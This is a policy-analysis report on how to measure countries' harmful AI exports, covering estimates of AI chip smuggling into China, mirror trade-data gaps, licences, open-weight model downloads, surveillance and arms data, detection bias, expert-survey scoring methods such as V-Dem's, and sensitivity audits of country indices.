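Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as more than one. Epoch AI sees a 90% chance that the true figure lies within the range. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

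Epoch AI used two methods, which it calls diversion and resale. The diversion method starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. The researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, left out attempts that they knew had failed, and got a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then corrected for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

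estimated volume = (alleged volume × share that is accurate) / detection rate

The detection rate affects the estimate most. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. A detection rate of 10% then implies a total of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% implies fewer than 190,000. Epoch AI treats that whole range as plausible (one of its notes gives 10% to 60% instead) and uses a median of about 25%. It chose this figure partly by analogy with tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25%, and corporate fraud, where it puts it at 33%. It reasons that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments, which makes chip smuggling more like fraud than like drug smuggling. The analogy is sensible, but it means the detection rate is based partly on evidence from other crimes.

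Two cases make up 89% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from half to all of the $2.5 billion. The other case is based on about 50,000 unexplained Nvidia chips at Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. No court has tested this allegation, and Epoch AI's range for the case starts at zero.

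The resale method starts from the grey market inside China:

estimated volume = (number of vendors × chips per vendor) / share of smuggled chips that vendors handle

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 vendors each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year and together handled about 82% of the trade. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, gives roughly 118,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000. The actual calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats this arithmetic many times with random values from each range. The vendor numbers come from journalists. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, while the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11.

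| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined estimate has a higher lower bound than either method alone because Epoch AI averages the simulated values from the two methods, and both values are seldom very low at once. Averaging two methods is a good way to reduce error if their errors have unrelated causes. These two rely on some of the same reporting and cases, so the combined range is probably too narrow.

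The resale method comes from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. To get this range, CNAS simulated many small orders through shell companies and fewer, larger orders through cloud companies serving as fronts. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

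Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for vendors and sales from CNAS. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure. The choice of unit matters more than the differences between the three estimates. Between 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's median rose by 66% when counted in chips but tripled in H100-equivalents, because smugglers moved to newer models.

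The main problem with using these estimates in a country index is that they all count chips arriving in China without dividing them among the countries the chips came through. A builder could divide the total in proportion to the alleged cases, but Malaysia would then receive 39% of it from the Megaspeed allegation alone, because the company's data centres are there. Epoch AI also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. American rules generally permitted such rentals when it made the estimate, but the rule of November 2026 now restricts them.

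### Comparing importers' and exporters' records

Trade statistics give a figure for each pair of countries. Each shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's records, and statisticians call comparing the two "mirror" analysis. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) applies this method to servers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

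Smuggling would produce such a gap if sellers hid the goods when they left Malaysia and buyers declared them honestly in China, and both are plausible. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, as Epoch AI notes, so an importer there has less reason to disguise a server. Malaysian customs officers have seized AI servers declared as electric components. If they miss such a shipment, it appears in Malaysia's statistics under the wrong code, or not at all, but in China's under the right one.

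The gap also has innocent explanations, and they differ in how much they could account for:

- **Freight and insurance.** Importers usually include these costs in the recorded value and exporters usually don't. Adding a generous 10% to Malaysia's figure raises it to $0.66 billion and still leaves a gap of more than $3.1 billion.
- **Indirect sales.** Importers generally record where goods were made, and exporters record the last destination they know of. If a company assembles servers in Malaysia and sells them through Hong Kong, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. This could explain a large part of the gap.
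- **Transit goods.** Many countries leave goods that only pass through a free-trade zone out of their export figures, whether or not the goods are legal.

Mirror gaps are common in trade unrelated to chips. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the United States records far less in imports from China than China records in exports to the United States, partly because American importers under-report. That gap grew by $25 billion in one year. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, lists tariffs, pandemic disruption to shipping, factories moving abroad and measurement drift as possible causes of gaps in China's trade records, and concludes that mirror data alone cannot separate them.

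Also counting Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong would show whether indirect sales could explain the gap. Calculating the same ratio for printers or laptops, which nobody needs to smuggle, would show what is normal for trade between Malaysia and China. If China's figure for printers were 1.2 times Malaysia's, a ratio above six for servers would be hard to explain by freight costs or poor record-keeping.

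The size of the gap is at least consistent with the other evidence. The Supermicro case implies a price of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China. This calculation assumes that every server in the gap held AI chips of a similar kind, which is unlikely.

A builder could calculate mirror gaps for most of the world, but the tariff codes don't separate AI chips from other goods. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 as a proxy for AI chips and finds that 218 countries imported $304 billion worth of goods under it in 2023. The code covers all kinds of processors and controllers, including those in cars and washing machines. OEC's code for servers, 847180, is narrower, with $35 billion of imports. The data also end in 2023, although OEC published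 them in March 2026.

National statistics come out sooner but can be coarser. Taiwan's public figures, for example, combine cheap notebooks with AI servers under heading 8471, according to Tom's Hardware. DGAP, a German think tank, puts China's "compute" exports in 2025 at €206.5 billion, but that total includes all kinds of computer hardware, so it would be a poor measure of AI supply.

Mirror analysis fails altogether if the paperwork is false in both countries. Chinese sellers have told journalists that they relabel chips as tea or toys, according to CNAS. If nobody corrects the label on arrival, the two countries' records agree and the transit country shows no sign of smuggling.

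### How many chips each country holds

Supply capacity is easier to estimate than smuggling, because most owners have no reason to hide their chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records with domestic production, and reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts individual supercomputers instead, and finds that the United States has 75% of their total performance and China 15%.

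Both methods probably understate secretive countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing as a lower bound because the data include only systems that researchers have verified. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also acknowledges that a machine's location is an imperfect guide to who uses it, since many owners rent their machines out over the internet. This is a reason for an export index to record hosting separately, because a country that hosts many rented servers may be an important source of computing power for foreign buyers even if it exports no chips.

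### Shipments, contracts and licences

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used documents on individual shipments to trace 50 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. That is 0.4% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese server records, even though C4ADS covered more countries and an extra year. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

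A list of shipments has few entries, but each one includes a route. The list also adds to official judgement by including Vietnam and India, which are not among the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singles out for diversion risk. But a country can appear on the list only if someone publishes or sells its shipment records, so a country that keeps them secret will have no cases.

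Procurement contracts identify the buyers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and identified 374 companies in the supply network. These records are good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence about transit countries, because C4ADS's examples name the buyer and sometimes the supplier but omit the route. A notice may also come before any purchase, as in one C4ADS example of a tender that a university had not yet awarded.

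Licences are the most direct official record of deliberate exports. In November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives released records of American approvals for chip exports to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), they cover licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 through May 2026. That is nearly twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025 together. None of these approvals would count as harmful under a legal definition, but many might under a capability definition.

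The licence entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so an index that treated approvals as exports would count chips that may never be shipped. Licence counts also jump when the rules change. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that a rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for chip shipments to the five diversion-risk countries. Applications for those countries will rise from that date even if trade stays the same.

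*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses location verification, a group of methods that help regulators determine where a chip is. If these methods became widely used, direct observation would replace much of the inference described above, but outsiders could use the results only if companies or regulators published them.

Transfers of expertise leave fewer traces than shipments of hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million after admitting that employees had transferred sensitive chip-design technology to a Chinese university. An index can count this as one case or record the penalty, but neither figure measures how much knowledge was transferred.

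### Open-weight models

A developer who publishes a model's weights makes them available in nearly every country at once, and anyone who downloads them can pass on copies without telling anybody. A public release therefore has a date and a developer's country, but no destination. Any indicator that needs a destination, such as exports to countries under an arms embargo, cannot be calculated for open-weight models.

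The simplest indicator is the number of models above a capability threshold released by each country's developers. Data on releases cover the whole world and are available within days. However, very few countries have developers that release models near the frontier, so almost every country would score zero and the indicator would hardly affect the rest of the ranking.

Downloads vary more between countries, and Lambert and Brand's totals are the obvious source. Download counts overstate use when a testing system fetches the same file every night, adding hundreds of downloads a year, and understate it when a company downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand machines. The developer's country can also be unclear. If a Brazilian team retrains a Chinese model and publishes the result, the new model could be attributed to either country.

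Usage figures avoid some of these problems but have others. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites a Chinese official who put daily use of Chinese models at about 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in March, up from about 100 billion at the start of 2024. The figure does not separate users in China from users abroad, so it cannot be used to measure exports.

Government records are unlikely to fill the gap, because the two countries whose models are downloaded most, China and the United States, will produce few or no official records of open-model exports. China's draft controls of October 2026 exempt open-source technology that is already public, so the commerce ministry would have no licences on file for the most downloaded models. The simpler licensing that the ministry plans for open-source exports might produce a list of new releases, but the ministry would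 have to publish it. The American control on model weights, since removed, never covered open models.

Thefts of model weights are even harder to count. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft, or may notice and choose not to disclose it.

### Surveillance tools, spyware and weapons

To measure exports with the Carnegie Endowment's AI Global Surveillance Index, an index builder would have to regroup its data by the supplier's home country and count the foreign governments that each country's companies supply. A country whose companies supply 40 governments would then score higher than one whose companies supply five.

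The result would show reach rather than volume, because a trial of a few cameras counts as much as a national network. It would also include lawful policing. A builder could count only sales to autocracies, since Carnegie publishes a regime score for each country. The score is the simple average of three democracy ratings, and it sorts countries into four types. A country with 4.9 is an electoral autocracy and one with 5.0 is an electoral democracy, so a tenth of a point in a customer's score could change the supplier's count. The ratings date from 2018 and 2019, so a builder would need to replace them with current ones.

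Spyware researchers count companies rather than customers. The Atlantic Council's two *Mythical Beasts* studies, the newest inventories, map vendors, investors and resellers by country but have no comparable figures for sales, so a vendor with one customer counts as much as one with thirty. Individual sales usually become public through leaks, court cases or traces of the spyware on a victim's phone. Journalists and activists who know whom to ask for help are most likely to have their phones examined, so buyers who spy on less well-connected people probably show up less often.

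The standard source for weapons is SIPRI's Arms Transfers Database, which records deliveries of major conventional weapons between states from 1950 onwards. SIPRI values each delivery by the military capability it transfers rather than the price paid, so sales and gifts can be compared. The database has no field for AI. An index builder could use armed drones and guided missiles as a proxy, but many of these contain little AI, and much military AI is found elsewhere. The database would not include a targeting program like Israel's Lavender, because it is software, or an update that adds automatic target recognition to a drone years after delivery. It also leaves out the smallest drones, which armies buy in large numbers.

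Arms deliveries vary a lot from year to year, so SIPRI generally compares five-year periods. Five-year averages are steadier but slower to show changes. If a country began exporting AI-guided weapons last year, only one of the five years would include those exports.

### Detection bias

All records of illegal transfers depend on someone finding the transfer and making it public. The expected number of cases on record is:

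recorded cases = actual transfers × share detected × share of those made public

Countries with active prosecutors and a free press have higher values for the last two terms. Take two invented countries:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Actual diversions | 20 | 100 |
| Share detected | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those made public | 80% | 20% |
| Cases on record | 8 | 2 |

P appears four times as risky as Q, although Q has five times as many diversions.

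Two seizures in Malaysia show the difficulty of deciding what to count. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, describes the seizure of 72 servers in June. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officers at the same airport seized another 30 in October. Customs officials link both shipments to one syndicate that attempted five smuggling operations, so a database could record one syndicate, two seizures or five attempts. The June shipment had more than twice as many servers as the October one, but the two were worth almost the same.

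Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips only in 2025. An identical shipment a few years earlier would have broken no such rule and produced no case. Officials have not named the origin or destination country of the October servers, so an index that records every country's role in a transfer would have to leave both blank.

Seizures like these are evidence about two separate parts of a leakage score. They suggest that exposure is high, because smugglers clearly want to use the route, and that customs inspections work. Counting them as leakage would be a mistake, because the chips did not get through and because it would give other governments a reason to stop announcing seizures.

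Dividing each country's recorded cases by its estimated detection rate would correct the bias in principle. Q's two recorded cases, divided by a combined rate of 2%, give the correct total of 100. But nobody knows these rates, and a builder who guessed 1% would get 200. Chance also distorts the estimates. If cases come to light independently, a country that averages two recorded cases a year will have none in about one year in seven, and its estimate for that year will be zero whatever rate is used.

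Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those on neither list. This method is called capture–recapture. Suppose prosecutors document 20 smuggling networks in a region, journalists document 15, and five are on both lists. The journalists found a quarter of the prosecutors' networks. If they also found a quarter of all networks, the total is 15 / 0.25 = 60. This works only if the lists are independent. Journalists and prosecutors learn about networks from each other's work, so the overlap is likely to be too large and the estimate too low.

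Foreign evidence about a transit country depends less on that country's openness than its own records do. In a Florida case described by Fortune, American prosecutors alleged that a sham property company had sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The case gives an index a record for both countries, whether or not their own police investigate. An index could avoid penalising governments for their own investigations by counting only cases that came to light outside the country being scored.

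The drawback is that foreign investigators have their own priorities. American agencies look hardest for American chips going to China and may have little interest in, say, European surveillance tools going to Africa. The number of cases they find also depends on their budgets. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS has $55 million a year for export enforcement. The White House asked for a 64% increase in BIS's total budget for 2026. More investigators would probably find more cases, and an index builder who ignored the budget would read the increase as growth in smuggling.

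### Candidate indicators

The supply capacity component can use data on chip holdings, and the exposure component can use data on seizures and foreign prosecutions. Licences, supplier counts and arms deliveries belong in the deliberate-export score. The builder should leave at least one dataset of actual transfers out of the index to test the scores later. The delays in the table are approximate.

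| Channel | Indicator | Coverage | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI computing power held (Epoch AI) | Worldwide, by estimate | Months | Understates secretive countries |
| Chips | Gap between importers' and exporters' server records | About 200 countries | Months in national data, over two years in OEC's | Counts indirect sales and transit goods as smuggling |
| Chips | Shipments traced in trade documents (C4ADS) | Countries with accessible shipment records | One to three years | Misses goods with false labels |
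| Chips | Alleged diversions by transit country (Epoch AI's case list) | Mainly routes to China that American authorities or the press investigate | A year or more | Depends on a few large, unproven cases |
| Chips | Seizures | Countries that announce them | Weeks | Makes active customs services look worse |
| Chips | Export licences | Few countries with public records | About six months in the American release | Includes chips that never ship |
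| Models | Open-weight releases above a capability threshold | Worldwide | Days | Gives almost every country zero |
| Models | Downloads by developer's country (Lambert and Brand) | Worldwide | Months | Inflated by automated downloads, blind to later copying |
| Surveillance | Foreign governments supplied (Carnegie Endowment) | 176 countries | Years | Treats a small trial like a national system |
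| Spyware | Vendors, investors and resellers (Atlantic Council) | Best where company registries are open | A year or more | Makes countries with open registries look worse |
| Weapons | Deliveries of armed drones and guided missiles (SIPRI) | Worldwide | About a year, longer with five-year averages | Does not separate AI, leaves out software |

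## Expert surveys as a source of country scores

Public records reveal little about a government's willingness to export, or about how its officials enforce the rules day to day. Licences show willingness only after a buyer has applied, so a state that would sell spyware to any police force but has had no offers has the same empty record as a state that would refuse every buyer. Trade statistics don't show when a customs officer takes a bribe to let a crate through, or when an exporter drops a sale after a quiet call from the licensing office. Former licensing officials, investigators and compliance staff at chip makers may know about such things, and an index builder can ask them to rate countries. This is a separate task from helping to set the index's weights.

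### The World Cybercrime Index

The closest precedent is a survey on profit-driven cybercrime, which also crosses borders and whose perpetrators also hide their location. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) uses an expert survey because the other evidence pointed to the wrong places. Technical data trace an attack to the computers that carried it out, which may be hijacked machines on another continent. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* maps internet addresses linked to cybercrime and finds most of them in high-income regions, with few in Africa outside South Africa. The expert survey, by contrast, ranks Nigeria fifth in the world. Court cases identify offenders, but they have the same detection bias as smuggling records.

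Bruce and colleagues invited only people with at least five years' work in cybercrime intelligence, investigation or attribution, and excluded academics and writers who don't track offenders themselves. They found most participants through referrals. Of the 245 people they contacted, 92 completed the anonymous survey between March and October 2021.

The survey covered five types of crime: technical products and services (such as malware), attacks and extortion, data and identity theft, scams, and money laundering. For each type, an expert could name up to five countries as the most significant sources, and then rated each from 1 to 10 on the impact of its crime and on its offenders' professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for one type of crime is

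score = average rating × (number of experts who named the country / 92) × 10

A country that all 92 experts named and rated 10 would score 100. The overall score combines the five types in a similar way, using the country's share of all 460 possible nominations.

| Rank | Country | Average rating (of 10) | Overall score (of 100) | Highest score by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia | 8.8 | 58.4 | Technical products, 82.2 |
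| 2 | Ukraine | 8.3 | 36.4 | Technical products, 53.0 |
| 3 | China | 7.9 | 27.9 | Technical products, 40.2 |
| 4 | United States | 7.5 | 25.0 | Data theft, 30.4 |
| 5 | Nigeria | 6.8 | 21.3 | Scams, 52.2 |
| 6 | Romania | 7.1 | 14.8 | Data theft, 22.5 |
| 15 | Moldova | 7.4 | 2.6 | Technical products, 6.7 |

A country's rank depends mostly on how many experts named it. Across the top 15 countries, the highest average rating is only 1.5 times the lowest, while the highest overall score is 23 times the lowest. Moldova's offenders got higher ratings than Nigeria's, yet Nigeria's score is eight times as high because far more experts named it. The method works well for finding the main hubs but badly for ranking the rest, since a country that every expert considered the sixth-largest source would score zero. About half of the 197 countries got no nominations. A survey on AI exports that used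 the same method would probably pick out whichever transit countries had recently been in the news. To score the other countries, the builder would have to assign countries to experts instead of letting the experts choose.

The panel was also unbalanced, with 39 experts from Europe, 27 from North America, 11 from the Asia-Pacific region, eight from Africa and three from South America. Some respondents were unsure whether to attribute money laundering to the country where criminals organise it or the one where they collect the cash. An export survey would create the same confusion over makers, sellers and transit states unless it asked about each role separately. Bruce and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that their top countries match those in published case studies, but this is fairly weak support because the experts probably know the same cases.

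### How V-Dem turns ratings into scores

Most surveys average the experts' ratings (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018, *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*). An average is misleading if one expert's "often" is another's "sometimes". Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg with over 4,200 country experts, uses a statistical model to correct for such differences. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains the model.

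About five experts rate each country independently on narrow questions. One question asks how far the state respects freedom from political killings, from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). The model treats each rating as the result of a short chain of events:

1. The country has a true but hidden (latent) level, z, of whatever the question is about.
2. The expert perceives z with a random error. The typical size of this error, σ, is larger for less reliable experts.
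3. The expert converts this perception into a rating using personal cut-off points, τ. A harsh expert and a lenient one have different cut-offs.

The probability that an expert gives rating k is then

F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution (the area under the bell curve up to a given point). A computer estimates z for every country together with σ and τ for every expert. It draws 1,800 plausible values of each z. The median is the country's score, and the spread of the values gives an interval around it.

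The model can separate an expert's harshness from a country's poor performance only if experts have rated some of the same cases. Most V-Dem experts rate just one country, so V-Dem asks some of them to rate a second. Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries without names or dates. If one expert tends to rate the same vignettes higher than another does, their cut-offs probably differ. In 2018 V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about a fifth of the total, because experts disagreed too much about how to rank them.

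To see how much this can matter, suppose three experts rate country M and three others rate country N on how often officials knowingly let smuggled chips through, from 0 (never) to 4 (routinely). Vignettes show that M's experts are harsh and N's are lenient. On a hidden scale from 0 to 100, M's experts move up a rating at 10, 30, 50 and 70, while N's move up at 30, 50, 70 and 90. The vignettes also show that N's third expert is erratic, so that expert gets a quarter of the normal weight.

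| | Country M | Country N |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Plain average | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Hidden levels that the ratings imply | 50–70, 50–70, 50–70 | 50–70, 50–70, 70–90 |
| Average of the midpoints | 60 | 67 |
| Average with less weight on the erratic expert | 60 | 62 |

The plain average makes M look clearly worse. Correcting for the cut-offs puts N ahead, and correcting for reliability almost eliminates the difference. With only three experts per country, the intervals would overlap, so the index should treat the two as tied. V-Dem's real model uses probabilities instead of midpoints and also starts from the experts' average rating, weighted by how confident they say they are. Where experts have few cases in common, the score stays close to that average.

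Pemstein and colleagues use ratings of political killings in the Netherlands from 1900 to 2014 to illustrate the model's advantage over averaging. When they average the ratings, the 95% intervals for the Nazi occupation overlap with those for the other years, whereas the model clearly separates the occupation from the rest of the period.

V-Dem advises users that a difference between two scores is not just measurement error if their intervals do not overlap. But the intervals in its main dataset cover only 68% of the plausible values. If two such intervals are equally wide and just fail to overlap, there is still about an 8% chance that the countries belong in the opposite order. An index used to decide who can buy advanced chips should probably have wider intervals.

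Recruiting five different experts for each of 190 countries would require 950 people, about ten times as many as Bruce and colleagues recruited, so an AI export survey would have to ask each expert about many countries. That would make cut-offs easier to estimate, because more experts would rate the same countries, but any mistaken belief they shared would affect many scores.

### Reputation and mood

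Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that their model largely assumes experts have no systematic bias other than differences in cut-offs, and so are right on average. A dispute over democracy ratings has tested this assumption.

Expert-based indices show a modest worldwide decline in democracy over the past decade. Little and Meng point out in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that more factual measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, have stayed roughly flat. They suggest that experts may have become gloomier or stricter, partly because the media now cover threats to democracy so heavily. But they accept that factual measures may miss real decline, for example if leaders have switched to subtler methods. Treisman (2024) notes in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* that vivid or widely reported possibilities come to mind more easily, which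 would produce such a bias in experts.

V-Dem's researchers replied with several tests. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argue that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, however, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Pessimistic experts should also have lowered their own earlier ratings, but fewer than 1.4% of experts changed past scores on any given indicator, and those who did tended not to make them more pessimistic.

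Neither test is conclusive. News coverage concentrates on a few countries, so a bias that comes from the news could also be uneven across countries. And if few experts revise old scores, their revisions are weak evidence of how experts rate new events. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their model probably could not correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time. Little and Meng reply that none of the tests directly addresses the bias they have in mind.

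*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking experts about democracy worldwide changes how they rate their own country. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. A random half answered the question about the world before rating the trend in their own country, from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large increase). Their average rating was 0.31, against 0.35 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so it could be due to chance. The same question lowered ratings of local restaurants from 0.71 to 0.63, which was statistically significant.

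Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep pessimism about the world out of judgements in their own field. This seems too strong, because the interval for the effect on democracy ratings easily includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. One survey question is also a much weaker influence than years of bad news. Still, Weidmann (2024) finds in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* that even dramatic events in a country shortly before the rating have only a small effect, mostly on questions directly related to them. Mood therefore probably distorts V-Dem's scores only slightly.

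Experts on AI exports may be easier to sway. V-Dem's raters mostly live in the country they rate or are citizens of it, whereas few people have seen a chip-smuggling route at first hand. Many would rely on the same court filings and think-tank estimates. If n experts make errors of equal size that correlate at ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.6, five experts are worth about 1.5, and fifty are worth only 1.6. The model could also mistake this agreement for reliability and report an interval that is too narrow. A lone expert with inside knowledge would look unreliable for disagreeing with the others and lose weight.

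Narrow questions should help. V-Dem, for example, never asks its experts how democratic a country is. An export survey could likewise ask how often a government's licensing office refused surveillance sales over human rights last year, rather than how irresponsible the government is. Factual indicators aren't automatically safer than expert judgments. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of counting a country as democratic if its official name contains the word "democratic". Every coder would reach the same result, but they would all classify North Korea as a democracy.

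### Rating rivals

National loyalty is a harder problem, because many of the best-informed people work for or advise governments that compete over AI. The nearest evidence again comes from democracy ratings. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas, 2025) compares national and foreign experts and finds that nationals usually rate their own country more favourably. It finds some support for three explanations: nationals have different information, they understand democracy differently, and they favour their own group. Only the third is simply bias, so excluding nationals would also discard useful knowledge.

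In the cybercrime survey, by contrast, Bruce and colleagues found that experts had a slight tendency to give higher ratings, meaning worse crime, to countries where they lived or held citizenship. European and North American experts, however, rated countries in those two regions lower than countries elsewhere. The higher ratings for home countries may be because investigators know more about criminals there. But experts may be more defensive about exports that their own government has licensed than about crime at home.

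Suppose an American exporter and a Chinese exporter each deserve a harm score of 50. Every expert scores their own country's exporter correctly but adds 20 points to the rival's score. A panel of 80 American and 20 Chinese experts would then give the Chinese exporter an average of 66 and the American one 54. V-Dem's method would not remove this gap, because it corrects for experts who are harsh on every country, and these experts are harsh only on the rival. It might widen the gap by treating the outnumbered Chinese experts as unreliable.

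Giving the two groups equal weight would put both exporters at 60. The biases cancel out only if they are equally strong, so the index should also publish each group's average and include experts from countries outside both blocs. Recruiting a balanced panel would be difficult. A Chinese expert who criticised Beijing's licensing might risk their career, and an American with a security clearance may not be free to answer. Anonymity makes both more likely to take part, but it prevents outsiders from checking who was on the panel.

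The builder can measure the bias directly by changing the country named in a survey question. For example, the question could describe the sale of a facial recognition system to a foreign police force, naming the seller's country as China for a random half of the experts and as France for the rest. Any difference in average ratings beyond chance would come from the label. Whole countries are harder to disguise, because most experts would recognise a small state with a large spyware industry, or the home of the world's leading chip designer, without being told its name.

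The builder can also test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Each expert might give 90% confidence ranges for ten quantities, such as the number of AI servers that a customs service seized last year. About nine of the ten ranges should contain the true figure. An expert with five or fewer correct ranges is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 500 tries. The answers should be published only after the survey closes, so that nobody can look them up. This method tests knowledge of seizures and shipments much better than knowledge of what a government would be willing to sell, which has no published answer.

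Experts could also record the reasons for their scores. V-Dem's experts don't, according to Maerz and Weidmann's *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The paper proposes that a language model compile background information with references, which experts would check and rank by importance. A government that disputed its score could then challenge specific facts. The risk is that experts who read the same briefing would make the same mistakes.

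Using language models instead of experts as raters is cheap but replaces the experts' biases with the models' own. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García had two models from 2024 rate 171 countries on 53 V-Dem indicators for under €150. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave lower ratings than the experts in about 80% of countries, and Meta's Llama 3.1 gave higher ones in 97%. Both models matched the experts almost perfectly where the experts agreed, and differed most from them on the countries the experts found hardest to rate. Newer models may differ less from the experts.

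## Statistical audits of published AI governance indices

Anyone who builds a country index from trade records, expert ratings or both makes dozens of choices that another competent builder might make differently. A statistical audit recomputes the index with alternative choices to measure how much the ranking depends on them. No index of harmful AI exports exists yet, but several groups score countries on how they govern AI, and one of them has published a detailed audit.

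### Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis

Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola set out the usual procedure in 2005:

1. List the choices that a reasonable critic could dispute, such as how to fill gaps in the data, which weights to use and whether to add or multiply, along with the plausible alternatives.
2. Recompute all scores and ranks under many combinations of these alternatives.
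3. Report the range of ranks that each country takes, which is its rank interval.
4. Apportion the variance by working out what share of the movement each choice causes.

Steps 1 to 3 are uncertainty analysis, and step 4 is sensitivity analysis.

Take country A, the invented chip maker with strict controls, which scored 90 for supply capacity, 50 for exposure and 10 for control weakness. Suppose the builder hesitates between two formulas and three sets of weights. That gives six versions of the index, in which A competes with the invented countries B and C:

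| Formula | Weights | A's score | A's rank (1 = riskiest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Equal | 50 | Three-way tie |
| Ordinary average | Half on capacity | 60 | 1 |
| Ordinary average | Half on control weakness | 40 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | Equal | 36 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | Half on capacity | 45 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | Half on control weakness | 26 | 3 |

A's rank interval is 1 to 3, so this index cannot show whether A is the riskiest of the three countries or the safest.

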